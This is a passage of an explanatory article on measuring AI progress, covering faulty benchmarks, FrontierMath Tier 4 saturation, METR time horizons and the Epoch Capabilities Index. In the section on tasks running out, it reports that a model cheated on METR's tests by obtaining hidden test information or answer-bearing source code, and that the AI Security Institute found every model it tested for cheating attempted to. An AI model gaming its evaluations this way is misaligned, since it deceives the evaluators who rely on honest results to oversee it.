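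Broken tasks alone can't explain the rise from 23.3% to 80.3%. The gain on the sound tasks would be smallest if 249 tasks were broken, the larger of the two counts, and the early model passed none of them while the later one passed them all. Even then, the pass rate on the 482 sound tasks would have risen from 35% (170 tasks) to 70% (338 tasks). Copying, contamination and better harnesses could account for part of that remaining gain, but nobody has published a figure for how much.

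Claims about faulty benchmarks also need checking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, gives rates of invalid questions from 2% on one part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. But its chart plots "Precision@50", which normally means the share of real faults among the 50 questions that a screening method ranked as most suspicious. On that reading, reviewers confirmed faults in 21 of the 50 GSM8K questions flagged. That would be a good result for the screening method, but it would not show that 42% of the whole test is invalid.

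### Who ran it, and who had seen the questions

Developers can choose the harness, the settings and which run to report. Digital Applied examined 100 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and found that 99 came from the developers themselves. On SWE-bench Pro, it found a 17.3-point gap between the score Anthropic reported for a Claude model and the result in a standardised test. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, uses one set-up for every model, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. This makes the models easier to compare but does not remove the broken tasks.

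Outside testers make mistakes of a different kind. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the record of a mathematics benchmark, lists a score of 2% for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025. Network errors had interrupted 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally marked those as wrong, so the score doesn't show whether Grok 4 could have solved them.

Keeping the questions private reduces contamination, provided they really are private. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 non-public problems in Tier 4, its hardest level, along with their solutions. Epoch withholds the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should do better on the 28. But in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, Epoch reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The groups are too small for that difference to mean much, but it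 shows no sign that OpenAI's access inflated the score.

The surest protection is to write new questions. First Proof, a group of mathematicians, gives AI systems small batches of research problems. Scientific American reports that for six or seven of the ten problems in the second batch, at least one AI gave an essentially correct answer. This count combines several systems, so it can be higher than any single system's score. New batches are also a poor way to measure a trend. If the next result is eight out of ten, the models may have improved or the problems may have been easier.

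### FrontierMath Tier 4, step by step

Tier 4 of FrontierMath is a set of research-level problems that can take experts weeks to solve and have answers a program can check. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. In May 2026, *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported 48% for a Google agent system, which solved 23 of 48 problems in a blind test run by Epoch. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

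| Date | Best score | Log-odds | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | about 5% | −2.9 | | | |
| May 2026 | 48% | −0.1 | 43 | 2.9 | 0.29 |
| September 2026 | 97.6% | 3.7 | 50 | 3.8 | 0.95 |

The two steps are similar in percentage points, but the second is about a third larger in log-odds. It also took four months instead of ten, so the monthly rate in log-odds appears to have more than tripled. Most of that increase comes from the shorter interval. Even in percentage points, the monthly gain nearly tripled, from 4.3 to 12.4. But three things changed along the way, so this may be weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks.

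Correcting a benchmark's problems can raise a system's score without any improvement in the system. In June 2026 Epoch replaced the benchmark with a corrected edition, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Early human reviews had suggested that about one problem in 20 needed correction, and an AI-assisted audit found the rest. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If no system could get credit for those 19, the highest possible score on the old set was about 62%, and Google's 48% was 77% of that maximum. This is very close to the 75.6% that the same system scores on the corrected set, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). The rise from 48% to 75.6% is 1.2 in log-odds, almost a third of the second step. GPT-5.5 went from 35.4% to 72.5%, which is more than the old maximum alone would predict,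 so something else about its runs probably changed.

The press has mixed scores from the two editions of FrontierMath. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* compared Fable 5's 88% on the corrected problems with a score of under 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 from early 2026, before the correction.

The middle score comes from a language model inside an elaborate agent harness, but the base model alone scored 19%. The September score comes from Astra in Epoch's ordinary harness.

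In November 2025 Epoch raised the token limit for each problem tenfold because models kept reaching it. Google's system ran without the limits that applied to others. Some of the first rise in scores therefore came from looser limits.

The agent harness and bigger budgets inflate the first step, and the corrected problems inflate the second. Nobody can subtract these effects precisely, so it is better to compare models on the corrected set alone. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which compiles Epoch's data, gives 19.5% for GPT-5 Pro and 97.6% for Astra. Digital Applied quotes 78.0% for GPT-5.5 Pro. The corrected Tier 4 has 41 private problems, so each percentage corresponds to a whole number of solved problems.

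| Model | Date | Solved, out of 41 | Log-odds | Gain per month since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 8 | −1.42 | |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 32 | 1.27 | 0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 40 | 3.69 | 0.56 |

The rate still rises, but by about a third instead of more than threefold. If Astra had solved 39 problems instead of 40, its log-odds would be 2.97 and the later rate would be 0.39, slightly below the earlier one.

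Chance can easily produce a difference of one problem. *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that Epoch did on the old set. The model solved six problems each time, but not the same six, for a total of eight across both runs. LLM Reference also lists each model's best result from several settings (Astra's was at medium effort), and the best of several runs depends partly on luck.

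Going from 8 to 40 solutions on the same 41 problems in eleven months is clearly a very large improvement in this kind of mathematics. But these scores can't show that the improvement sped up.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them, as on MMLU. FrontierMath Tier 4 is now saturated too. Its record rose from 5% to 48% with an improvement of 2.9 in log-odds. Starting at 97.6%, the same improvement leads to 99.9%, which on a test with 41 problems is at most one more correct answer. GPT-6.1 Sol got all 41 right in a run that began on 29 September, so no later model can score higher. The Tier 4 record will therefore stay flat in 2027 whether or not progress slows. Detecting a slowdown requires a test on which the best models still get many problems wrong.

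Faulty questions further lower the highest score a model can reach. Before the correction, a model that could solve every valid Tier 4 problem might have stalled at around 62%, and observers could easily have concluded that AI had reached its limit in research mathematics.

Whether a test is saturated can also depend on the harness. On ARC-AGI-3, all six of Astra's effort settings scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which leaves hardly any room to tell them apart. With the Standard harness, their scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

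Costs can keep falling after scores have stopped rising. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Provider Adapter for $4,100. Its predecessor had scored 99.9% in September for almost $19,000. The score rose by a tenth of a percentage point, while the cost fell by 78% in under three months.

### Which tests still separated the models of November 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November. Their main rival was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz collected results from outside testers, and they show which benchmarks were still informative.

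| Benchmark | Scores | Did it separate the models? |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-6.2 Astra 98.5%, GPT-6.2 Sol 97.5% | No, both are near the maximum |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Astra 95.8%, Sol 85.8% | Yes, but with little room left |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | Astra 100%, Sol 98.2% | Hardly |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Astra 70.3%, Sol 54.9% | Yes |
| Ember-0, a robotics test | Astra 41%, previous best 20% | Yes |
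| Browser Use's test of web tasks | Sol 82%, GPT-6.1 Sol 81% | No, although there is room |

Astra also scored well above Fable 5.2 on the GDPx test, with its largest gains in science-heavy fields. It led on TasteVal, which is supposed to measure judgement in designing experiments, but Mowshowitz warns that some of the answers may have leaked. On two indices built from many benchmarks, the leading models were tied or nearly tied. Artificial Analysis put Fable 5.2 ahead of Astra at Fable's maximum setting and level with it one setting lower, so the order of the top two depended on how much the tester spent.

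OpenAI's own charts showed much the same thing. On most of them the two companies' best scores were similar, but OpenAI's models reached a given score at a far lower cost. Mowshowitz cautions that companies select such charts to make their products look good. He also found that most users' reactions to Astra were negative, often because it misjudged what they wanted, a fault that a model can have even if it scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

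## Combining many tests into one trend line

Benchmarks saturate, so no single test can show how far today's best models are from GPT-2. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that a chart of benchmark results is full of short, steep lines, which nobody can join because each measures something different.

METR and Epoch AI each have a way to put the tests on one scale. METR rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. Epoch uses benchmark scores, without human times, to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. Both methods give one number per model, and a large share of the claims that AI progress has sped up or slowed down depend on those numbers.

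### How METR builds a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. It has five steps.

1. **Collect tasks of very different lengths.** The first suite had 170. Picking out the shell script from a list of four files takes a person 3 seconds. Working out from examples how to convert data between two formats takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours. A program can score every task.
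2. **Time skilled people on them.** METR recorded more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of 1 hour and 4 hours give 2 hours. For 21 tasks METR had no usable timings, and its researchers estimated the length.
3. **Run the models.** Each model attempts each task about eight times. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark at about the level a person reaches.
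4. **Fit a curve.** For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
5. **Read off the horizon.** The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve in step 4 is the logistic curve p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) again, with x = β(ln h − ln t), where t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, x is zero and p is 50%. Since x is the log-odds of success, each doubling of task length lowers those odds by the same factor.

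The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, and the method does not count the time the AI takes. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in minutes.

METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. In the 2025 paper, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. That interval is proportionally much narrower than the one around any single model's horizon. If a suite's tasks are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the slope of the line hardly changes. METR is therefore more confident about the rate of growth than about any one model's horizon.

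In January 2026 METR moved to a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on it (METR, 2026). The new estimates generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals, which is reassuring about the method, although the two suites share many tasks.

### From a 50% horizon to a 90% horizon

Few people would hand over work to a system that fails half the time, so readers want to know the horizon at 90% or 99%. METR does not publish those figures, but readers can calculate them from two published points using its formula. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR put the model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite, and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes.

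- At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so the log-odds are ln 4 = 1.386. At 50% they are zero.
- The two horizons are 289 and 27 minutes, a ratio of 10.7, and ln 10.7 = 2.37.
- The slope β is 1.386 / 2.37 = 0.585. Each doubling of task length therefore lowers the log-odds by 0.585 × ln 2 = 0.41, which cuts the odds of success by a third.
- At 90% the odds are 9 to 1 and the log-odds are ln 9 = 2.197. Dividing by the slope gives 3.76, and e^3.76 is about 43. The 90% horizon is 289 / 43, or about 7 minutes.

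The same calculation gives a 99% horizon of 7 seconds. Only the suite's shortest tasks, which have a single step, are that quick. The figure comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve, and other reasonable assumptions give very different answers.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was usually four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, whereas for Opus 4.5 it was almost eleven times shorter. The slope for that one model may be partly noise. One can also doubt the logistic curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers the possibility that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, so that its success rate decays like a radioactive substance. All three curves in this table pass through 50% at 289 minutes:

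| Assumption | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve through both published values | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Logistic curve with a fivefold gap between 50% and 80% | 58 minutes | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Constant chance of failure per minute | 93 minutes | 44 minutes | 4 minutes |

At a 90% success rate, the horizon estimates differ by a factor of more than six, and at 99% by a factor of almost forty. The constant-failure curve fits Opus 4.5 poorly, since it puts the 80% horizon at 93 minutes instead of 27. But the data can't show what happens at very high success rates. Kwa and colleagues say they can't measure a 95% horizon with confidence because the suite is too small. A few faulty tasks, which a model fails regardless of its ability, are enough to spoil such an estimate.

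There is another reason to doubt the 7 minutes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of the newer suite. They replaced METR's straight line with a curve that lets difficulty rise faster at some task lengths than at others. On tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rose with length. Above and below that range, it rose about as METR assumes. The curve also predicted results left out of the fitting better than METR's method did.

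Both 27 minutes and 7 minutes lie in this flat stretch. If 7-minute tasks are about as hard for AI as 27-minute tasks, a model that succeeds on 80% of the longer ones will do only slightly better on the shorter ones, and might not reach 90% until tasks take less than 2 minutes. The 80% horizon is also unstable there, because a small change in the success rate can move the horizon from one end of the stretch to the other.

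Two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same Opus 4.5 runs. The model's 50% horizon was the highest METR had recorded, while its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. A horizon figure is therefore incomplete without its success rate.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Timing people is slow and expensive, and it limits METR to tasks that somebody has timed. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, can use any benchmark with scores from enough models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the statistical model behind it. Google DeepMind paid for the work and employs two of the paper's five authors.

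The model gives each AI system a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is the logistic function of α(C − D), which is 50% when capability equals difficulty. The slope depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, so scores go from very low to very high over a small range of capability.

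Benchmarks can be compared because some models have taken more than one. In an invented example with both slopes set to 1, an old model scores 73% on an easy test and a new model scores 73% on a hard one. Neither has taken the other's test. A third model, released between them, took both and scored 95% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one.

- Set the difficulty of the easy test to 0. The old model's 73% corresponds to log-odds of 1, so its capability is 1.
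- The middle model's 95% on the easy test corresponds to log-odds of about 3, so its capability is 3.
- Its 27% on the hard test corresponds to log-odds of −1. The hard test must be 1 unit above the middle model, at 4.
- The new model's 73% on the hard test puts it 1 unit above that test, at 5.

The old and new models are therefore 4 units apart, although they never faced the same question. If the middle model had scored 97% instead of 95% on the easy test, its capability would be about 3.5, and the estimates for the hard test and the new model would both rise by half a unit. A few faulty questions on an old test can therefore shift the estimate for a model that never took it. In practice, Epoch connects models and tests through many overlapping scores. Its 2025 fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, left out any model with three scores or fewer, and estimated every capability,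 difficulty and slope together.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. The predictions would stay the same if you added 10 to every capability and difficulty score, or if you doubled every score and halved the slopes. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the frontier rose by about 0.55 a year. For the public index, Epoch rescales the scores to more convenient numbers, with GPT-4 at about 126 and GPT-5 at 150.

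One ECI point is therefore about a twenty-fourth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A one-point gain would raise a score of 50% by roughly one percentage point on a benchmark with the same slope as WinoGrande, and by more on steeper benchmarks. A point doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of any particular skill.

Ho and colleagues also convert the scale into METR's. They compared models that appear in both datasets and fitted the formula horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58), with the horizon in minutes. The formula gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5, close to METR's own estimates. Each additional ECI point lengthens the horizon by about 17%, so the horizon doubles every four or five points. The fit explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. However, it describes models released up to 2025, and Naam objects to forecasts that extend it to later models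 and then treat the result as a measure of real work.

The ECI assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which its creators say is false because models have different strengths. Claude models scored better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models scored better than predicted on GeoBench. If companies put more effort into coding and Epoch adds more coding tests, the index will rise faster even if nothing else improves. Hardly any model does well on the newest and hardest benchmarks at first, so there is little information about where their midpoints lie, and Ho and colleagues think the fit overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

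Nguyen and Fithian sum up the choice between the two methods fairly. METR's unit is easy to understand, but it limits the measurement to tasks with known human completion times. Epoch can combine many more tests, but its number means little to anyone who doesn't know the scale.

### When the tasks ran out

A trend line made from many tests can also hit a ceiling, as the very wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 suggested. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. The last model METR added to the original chart was Claude Mythos, in May, at 16 hours or more.

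In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responded to the alarm over that result by arguing that plenty of room remained if METR required 80% or 95% success instead of 50%. This is a fair point for the 80% horizon, which falls at shorter task lengths, where the suite had more tasks. But a 95% horizon would mostly reflect a handful of odd or broken tasks because the suite had so few, a problem described two sections earlier.

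In June cheating made the problem worse. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it sometimes got hold of information about the hidden tests, or extracted source code that contained the expected answers. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* gives the three estimates that METR published:

| Treatment of runs in which the model cheated | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
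| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

Each row depends on an assumption about what the model would have done honestly. Counting the runs as failures assumes that it could not have solved those tasks, and counting them as successes assumes that it could. Even leaving them out assumes that the remaining runs are typical. That assumption fails if a model cheats mainly when a task is too hard for it, because removing those runs also removes its likely failures.

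The highest estimate, 270 hours, is 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. That is between four and five doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months, and the difference comes entirely from the scoring rule. METR said it did not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. There would have been little support for claiming that progress had exploded because the estimate was 270 hours, or that it had stopped because 11.3 hours was below METR's earlier estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

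The problem affects more than one company. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. Evaluators now have to read the records of what a model did, as well as check its answers, before they can calculate a horizon.

### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports new tests of publicly available models on skills that matter for AI research and development. In the second half of the title, the researchers add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The tests covered public models, so they do not show what companies' unreleased models can do.

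The new suite has far longer tasks than the original, and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR found some capabilities still improving exponentially. This is evidence that the trend did not end when the old suite ran out of hard tasks. The old chart could not have shown a slowdown or a continuation, because the best models had gone past the range it could measure.

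Longer tasks bring back a difficulty that METR had partly avoided. METR could pay several engineers to do a 20-minute task and time them, but few people will spend weeks on a test problem, so the lengths of the new long tasks are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that even in the previous suite, 29% of the task lengths were expert estimates, because METR had no timings or too few successful attempts. Suppose experts guess 100 hours for tasks that would take 200. A model that succeeds on half of them will get a horizon of 100 hours when it should get 200. If the experts guess too high, the horizon will be too long. Running the models more times won't reduce this error.

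Results were much weaker on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America attributes the contrast with coding to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a reward for success. Companies find this method harder to use when no program can check the answer at once, such as when choosing a new research direction.

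"Not one useful design" describes performance at one point in time, so it can't show how fast models are improving. Designs could go from hopeless to almost useful and the count would still be zero. The count also depends on what METR's staff, who design evaluations professionally, regard as useful. To detect progress, METR would need to grade the designs on a finer scale and repeat the exercise with older and newer models.

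Other evidence from the same month suggests that judgement involves several different skills. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested models on political science research. The newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Hall and Myers also mention a broader analysis of "experimental research taste" in which models had already passed human experts, with performance doubling every three months since December 2025. OpenAI also found that its agents' success varied widely between kinds of research work. METR's two tasks therefore show that models can fail completely at some open-ended tasks while their horizon on checkable tasks rises fast, but they don't prove that models are poor at judgement in general.

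Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long argued that AI is a normal technology, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised by the results. Naam also credited METR with trying to close the gap between benchmarks and real work.

### Are the tasks and the human times good enough?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin gives the most detailed criticism of the original measurements. He argues that the chart "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers.

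Witkin's first complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic, as METR itself says. They have clear goals because a program has to be able to score them. They also involve no other people or agents, seldom penalize a single mistake, and take place in an environment that doesn't change while the model thinks. METR rated its tasks on 16 such features to measure what it calls "messiness". On the messier half, no model in the 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time, and he thinks this should have been the headline.

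METR replies in the same paper that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length but improved on them at a similar rate, with no sign of a plateau. If that holds, messiness lowers the trend line without changing its slope. But the evidence covers only models from early 2025 or before, and even the messier half of the tasks were ones that a program could score. METR could not rule out a slower trend across the full range of a software engineer's work.

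Witkin also criticizes how METR measured human completion times. The largest set of tasks had about three successful attempts per task, mostly by engineers from METR staff's professional networks. METR paid them by the hour, so slower workers earned more, although it also offered bonuses for success and for the fastest time. If they were slower than typical engineers, the tasks look longer than they are and every horizon is too high.

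Here METR's own check partly supports him. Kwa and colleagues had contractors repair faults in METR's software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' success rates matched those expected from the contractors' times and were worse than those expected from the maintainers' times. A "four-hour" task therefore takes a skilled outsider four hours, but might take somebody who knows the code between 13 and 48 minutes. Employers estimating what AI could take over from experienced staff should shorten METR's horizons accordingly.

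But an error that multiplies all the times by the same factor does not change the doubling time. If every horizon in the 2025 paper was ten times too long, the trend would reach any given length 3.3 doublings later, or a little under two years. The doubling time changes only if the factor varies with the length of the task. Kwa and colleagues may have found such an error when they repeated their method on SWE-bench Verified. Its time estimates assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code, which may make the easy tasks look too short. Horizons on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's own suite.

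Contamination could also distort the rate. Witkin found public solutions for about a third of the task families he could identify in the HCAST set, which supplies most of the longer tasks. If newer models have memorised more of those solutions than older ones, part of the measured growth is recall, though nobody has shown how much.

Most of these points are sound, and together they make the absolute horizons hard to take literally. But they don't justify dismissing the chart as almost uninformative. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, a factor of 3,300, and neither slow contractors nor leaked solutions could plausibly explain an increase that large. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of METR's authors has answered the methodological criticism and stands by the central findings.

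In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis object to using human time as a measure of difficulty. The time it takes to count the words in a passage depends on the passage's length. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on *Hallelujah* on and off for half a decade, so it is hard to say how long the task of writing a song is. According to METR, GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes. Marcus and Davis reply that one could assemble one set of tasks that take people 30 seconds and another of tasks that take 20 minutes, with GPT-4 succeeding half the time on each.

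METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that how long a task takes a human strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it, at least on these software tasks. METR's explanation is that agents tend to have the skills for single steps but struggle to string many together. Longer tasks usually have more steps. There are many exceptions. Some puzzles about space or simple physics take a person a moment but are too hard for an AI, and some work that would take a person a very long time is quick for an AI.

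Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis shows that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well across the whole range from seconds to many hours, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes, where GPT-4's 4 minutes falls. Marcus and Davis therefore picked a good example, but they were wrong to conclude from it that the vertical axis makes no sense anywhere.

The result applies only to software, as the paper carefully states, but many people shared the chart without making that limit clear. Second Thoughts reports that readers took the chart as confirmation that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years, which the study doesn't claim.

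### No natural unit of capability

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no interval scale, meaning a scale on which every step is the same size. Temperature has one, because the step from 10 to 11 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 30 to 31. Nobody knows how to tell whether the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was as large as the step from GPT-5 to its successor, and better tasks and more human timings would not settle it. Every available measure tracks something related to capability, but equal differences in score may reflect unequal differences in capability, so a higher score is some evidence that a model is better but does not show how much better.

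Ho and colleagues' formulas illustrate the problem if we assume that a model's capability on their scale rises by exactly 0.55 a year from GPT-4's level. The third column converts that capability to a time horizon, and the fourth gives the score on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.7 and a slope of 4.

| Year | Capability | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 1% |
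| 1 | 2.15 | 29 minutes | 10% |
| 2 | 2.70 | 3.6 hours | 50% |
| 3 | 3.25 | 28 hours | 90% |
| 4 | 3.80 | 210 hours | 99% |

All three columns describe the same history. Capability rises in a straight line. The horizon gains 25 minutes in the first year and 182 hours in the last, which looks explosive. Progress on the benchmark speeds up until year 2, keeps that pace for a year and then almost stops. A writer could alarm readers by showing only the horizon column, or calm them by showing only the last part of the benchmark column.

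Counting the horizon in doublings would make it agree with the capability column, but this convention treats every doubling as equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian's results count against that. They estimate that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A constant doubling time would therefore hide a change of pace. While the best models were crossing the flat stretch, modest gains in ability produced large gains in horizon, but past 30 minutes each further doubling required a larger gain in ability.

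The right scale depends on what one wants to know, so a better statistical fit would not settle the choice either. For an employer, what matters may be whether checking the AI's work costs less than doing it by hand. Even a large gain may be worth nothing if it falls short of that point, though a small gain in reliability can be enough to reach it. For someone worried about AI that can automate research, the ability to choose good questions may matter more than another doubling on coding tasks.

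This objection applies to sceptics as much as to enthusiasts, because nobody can say that capability is exploding or levelling off without naming the scale. Some claims are safe without one. A model that solves nearly everything its predecessor solved, and much that its predecessor could not, is more capable on those tasks. One can also safely say that a quantity such as the 50% horizon on a fixed suite doubled in so many months, as long as the claim is only about that quantity. An abrupt change of slope is harder to dismiss as an effect of the scale than a gradual bend, because switching to another smooth scale can straighten a bend but cannot remove a corner.

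## Telling a change of pace from noise

Most claims that AI has suddenly sped up or stalled rest on a few months of results, which is very little data. A trend line for the frontier moves only when a model beats every earlier one, which happens a handful of times a year. Companies choose when to release models, so gains arrive unevenly, and every score has some error. Results can also appear long after the events they describe. In November 2026, for example, METR reported a speed-up at Anthropic that it estimated had begun in October 2025. The trend also depends on the start date the analyst chooses.

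### One series, two headlines

Epoch AI's table of record scores on its index, the ECI, includes these five entries. The last column scales each gain up to a full year.

| Date | Record score | Days since the row above | Gain | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | | | |
| 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 96 | 6.1 | 23 |
| 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 233 | 7.3 | 11 |
| 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 182 | 5.9 | 12 |
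| 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 124 | 6.6 | 19 |

If we split the series once, at August 2025, the rate of AI progress is 14.9 points a year both before and after. Splitting it into shorter periods makes the pace appear to change. A journalist using correct arithmetic could have written in August 2025 that the pace had halved, from 23 points a year to 11, and in June 2026 that it had jumped by 60%, from 12 points a year to 19.

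Measurement error also distorts the yearly rate more over a short window. When Epoch re-estimates the index with new data, a score can move by up to a point. If the February and June 2026 scores are each off by up to a point, the true gain between them could be anywhere from 4.6 to 8.6 points, and the yearly rate anywhere from 14 to 25. The same errors at the ends of the whole 21-month series leave the rate between 13.7 and 16.0. The error in the yearly rate is the error in the gain divided by the window's length in years, so a window five times as long cuts it to a fifth.

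Release dates affect the measured rate of progress as much as scores do. If the developer had released the June model 60 days later with the same score, the rate would have been 13 points a year instead of 19, and progress over the next interval would have looked faster.

A list of records is also biased. Some models hold a record partly because chance errors raised their scores. Such a record makes progress look faster in the months before it and slower in the months after, since the next model has to beat an inflated score.

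### Where the line begins

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for the 50% horizon from three starting dates, on the old and the new task suite. The last column shows the new-suite figure as growth per year.

| Models released since | Old suite | New suite | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

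On the new suite, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Extending each of the three trends from there gives a horizon of 19, 37 or 93 hours one year later, even though the trends are based on largely the same measurements.

Starting the trend line later makes sense if the pace really changed in 2024, because a line through all the data since 2019 would average two different periods and describe neither accurately. But a later start leaves fewer models to fit, and the new suite had only 11 record-setting models in total. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but no interval for the doubling time since 2024. According to the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first hint of a faster pace in 2024 was based on six models.

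The choice of tasks also affected the result. When METR switched to a new task suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones made the trend line steeper, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The new doubling time is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is weak reassurance because the two suites share so many tasks.

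A rate deserves more trust if it holds steady as new models are released. According to Dror Poleg's website, a later METR fit, with models up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of about 188 days over the whole period and about 129 days since 2023. Both are close to the January figures.

A single new model can hardly ever decide between such trends. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a January 2026 forecast that the most likely horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. The long-run trend gave slightly under 20 hours, but the forecast was higher because the recent pace might be faster. Within weeks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and many people took this as proof of the faster pace. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 to the release date of Opus 4.6 gives 6.9 hours with a doubling time of 196 days and 9.4 hours with one of 89 days. METR's wide interval for Opus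 4.6 started at 5 hours and included both values.

Checking the same model on a second measure helps distinguish a real jump from noise. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that at 80% success, Opus 4.6 lay on a straight line through the earlier models o3 and GPT-5.2, with no jump. The 50% and 80% time horizons had moved together in the past, so a jump in only one suggests noise, although it could also mean models were improving mainly on tasks they still often fail.

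### Testing for a break

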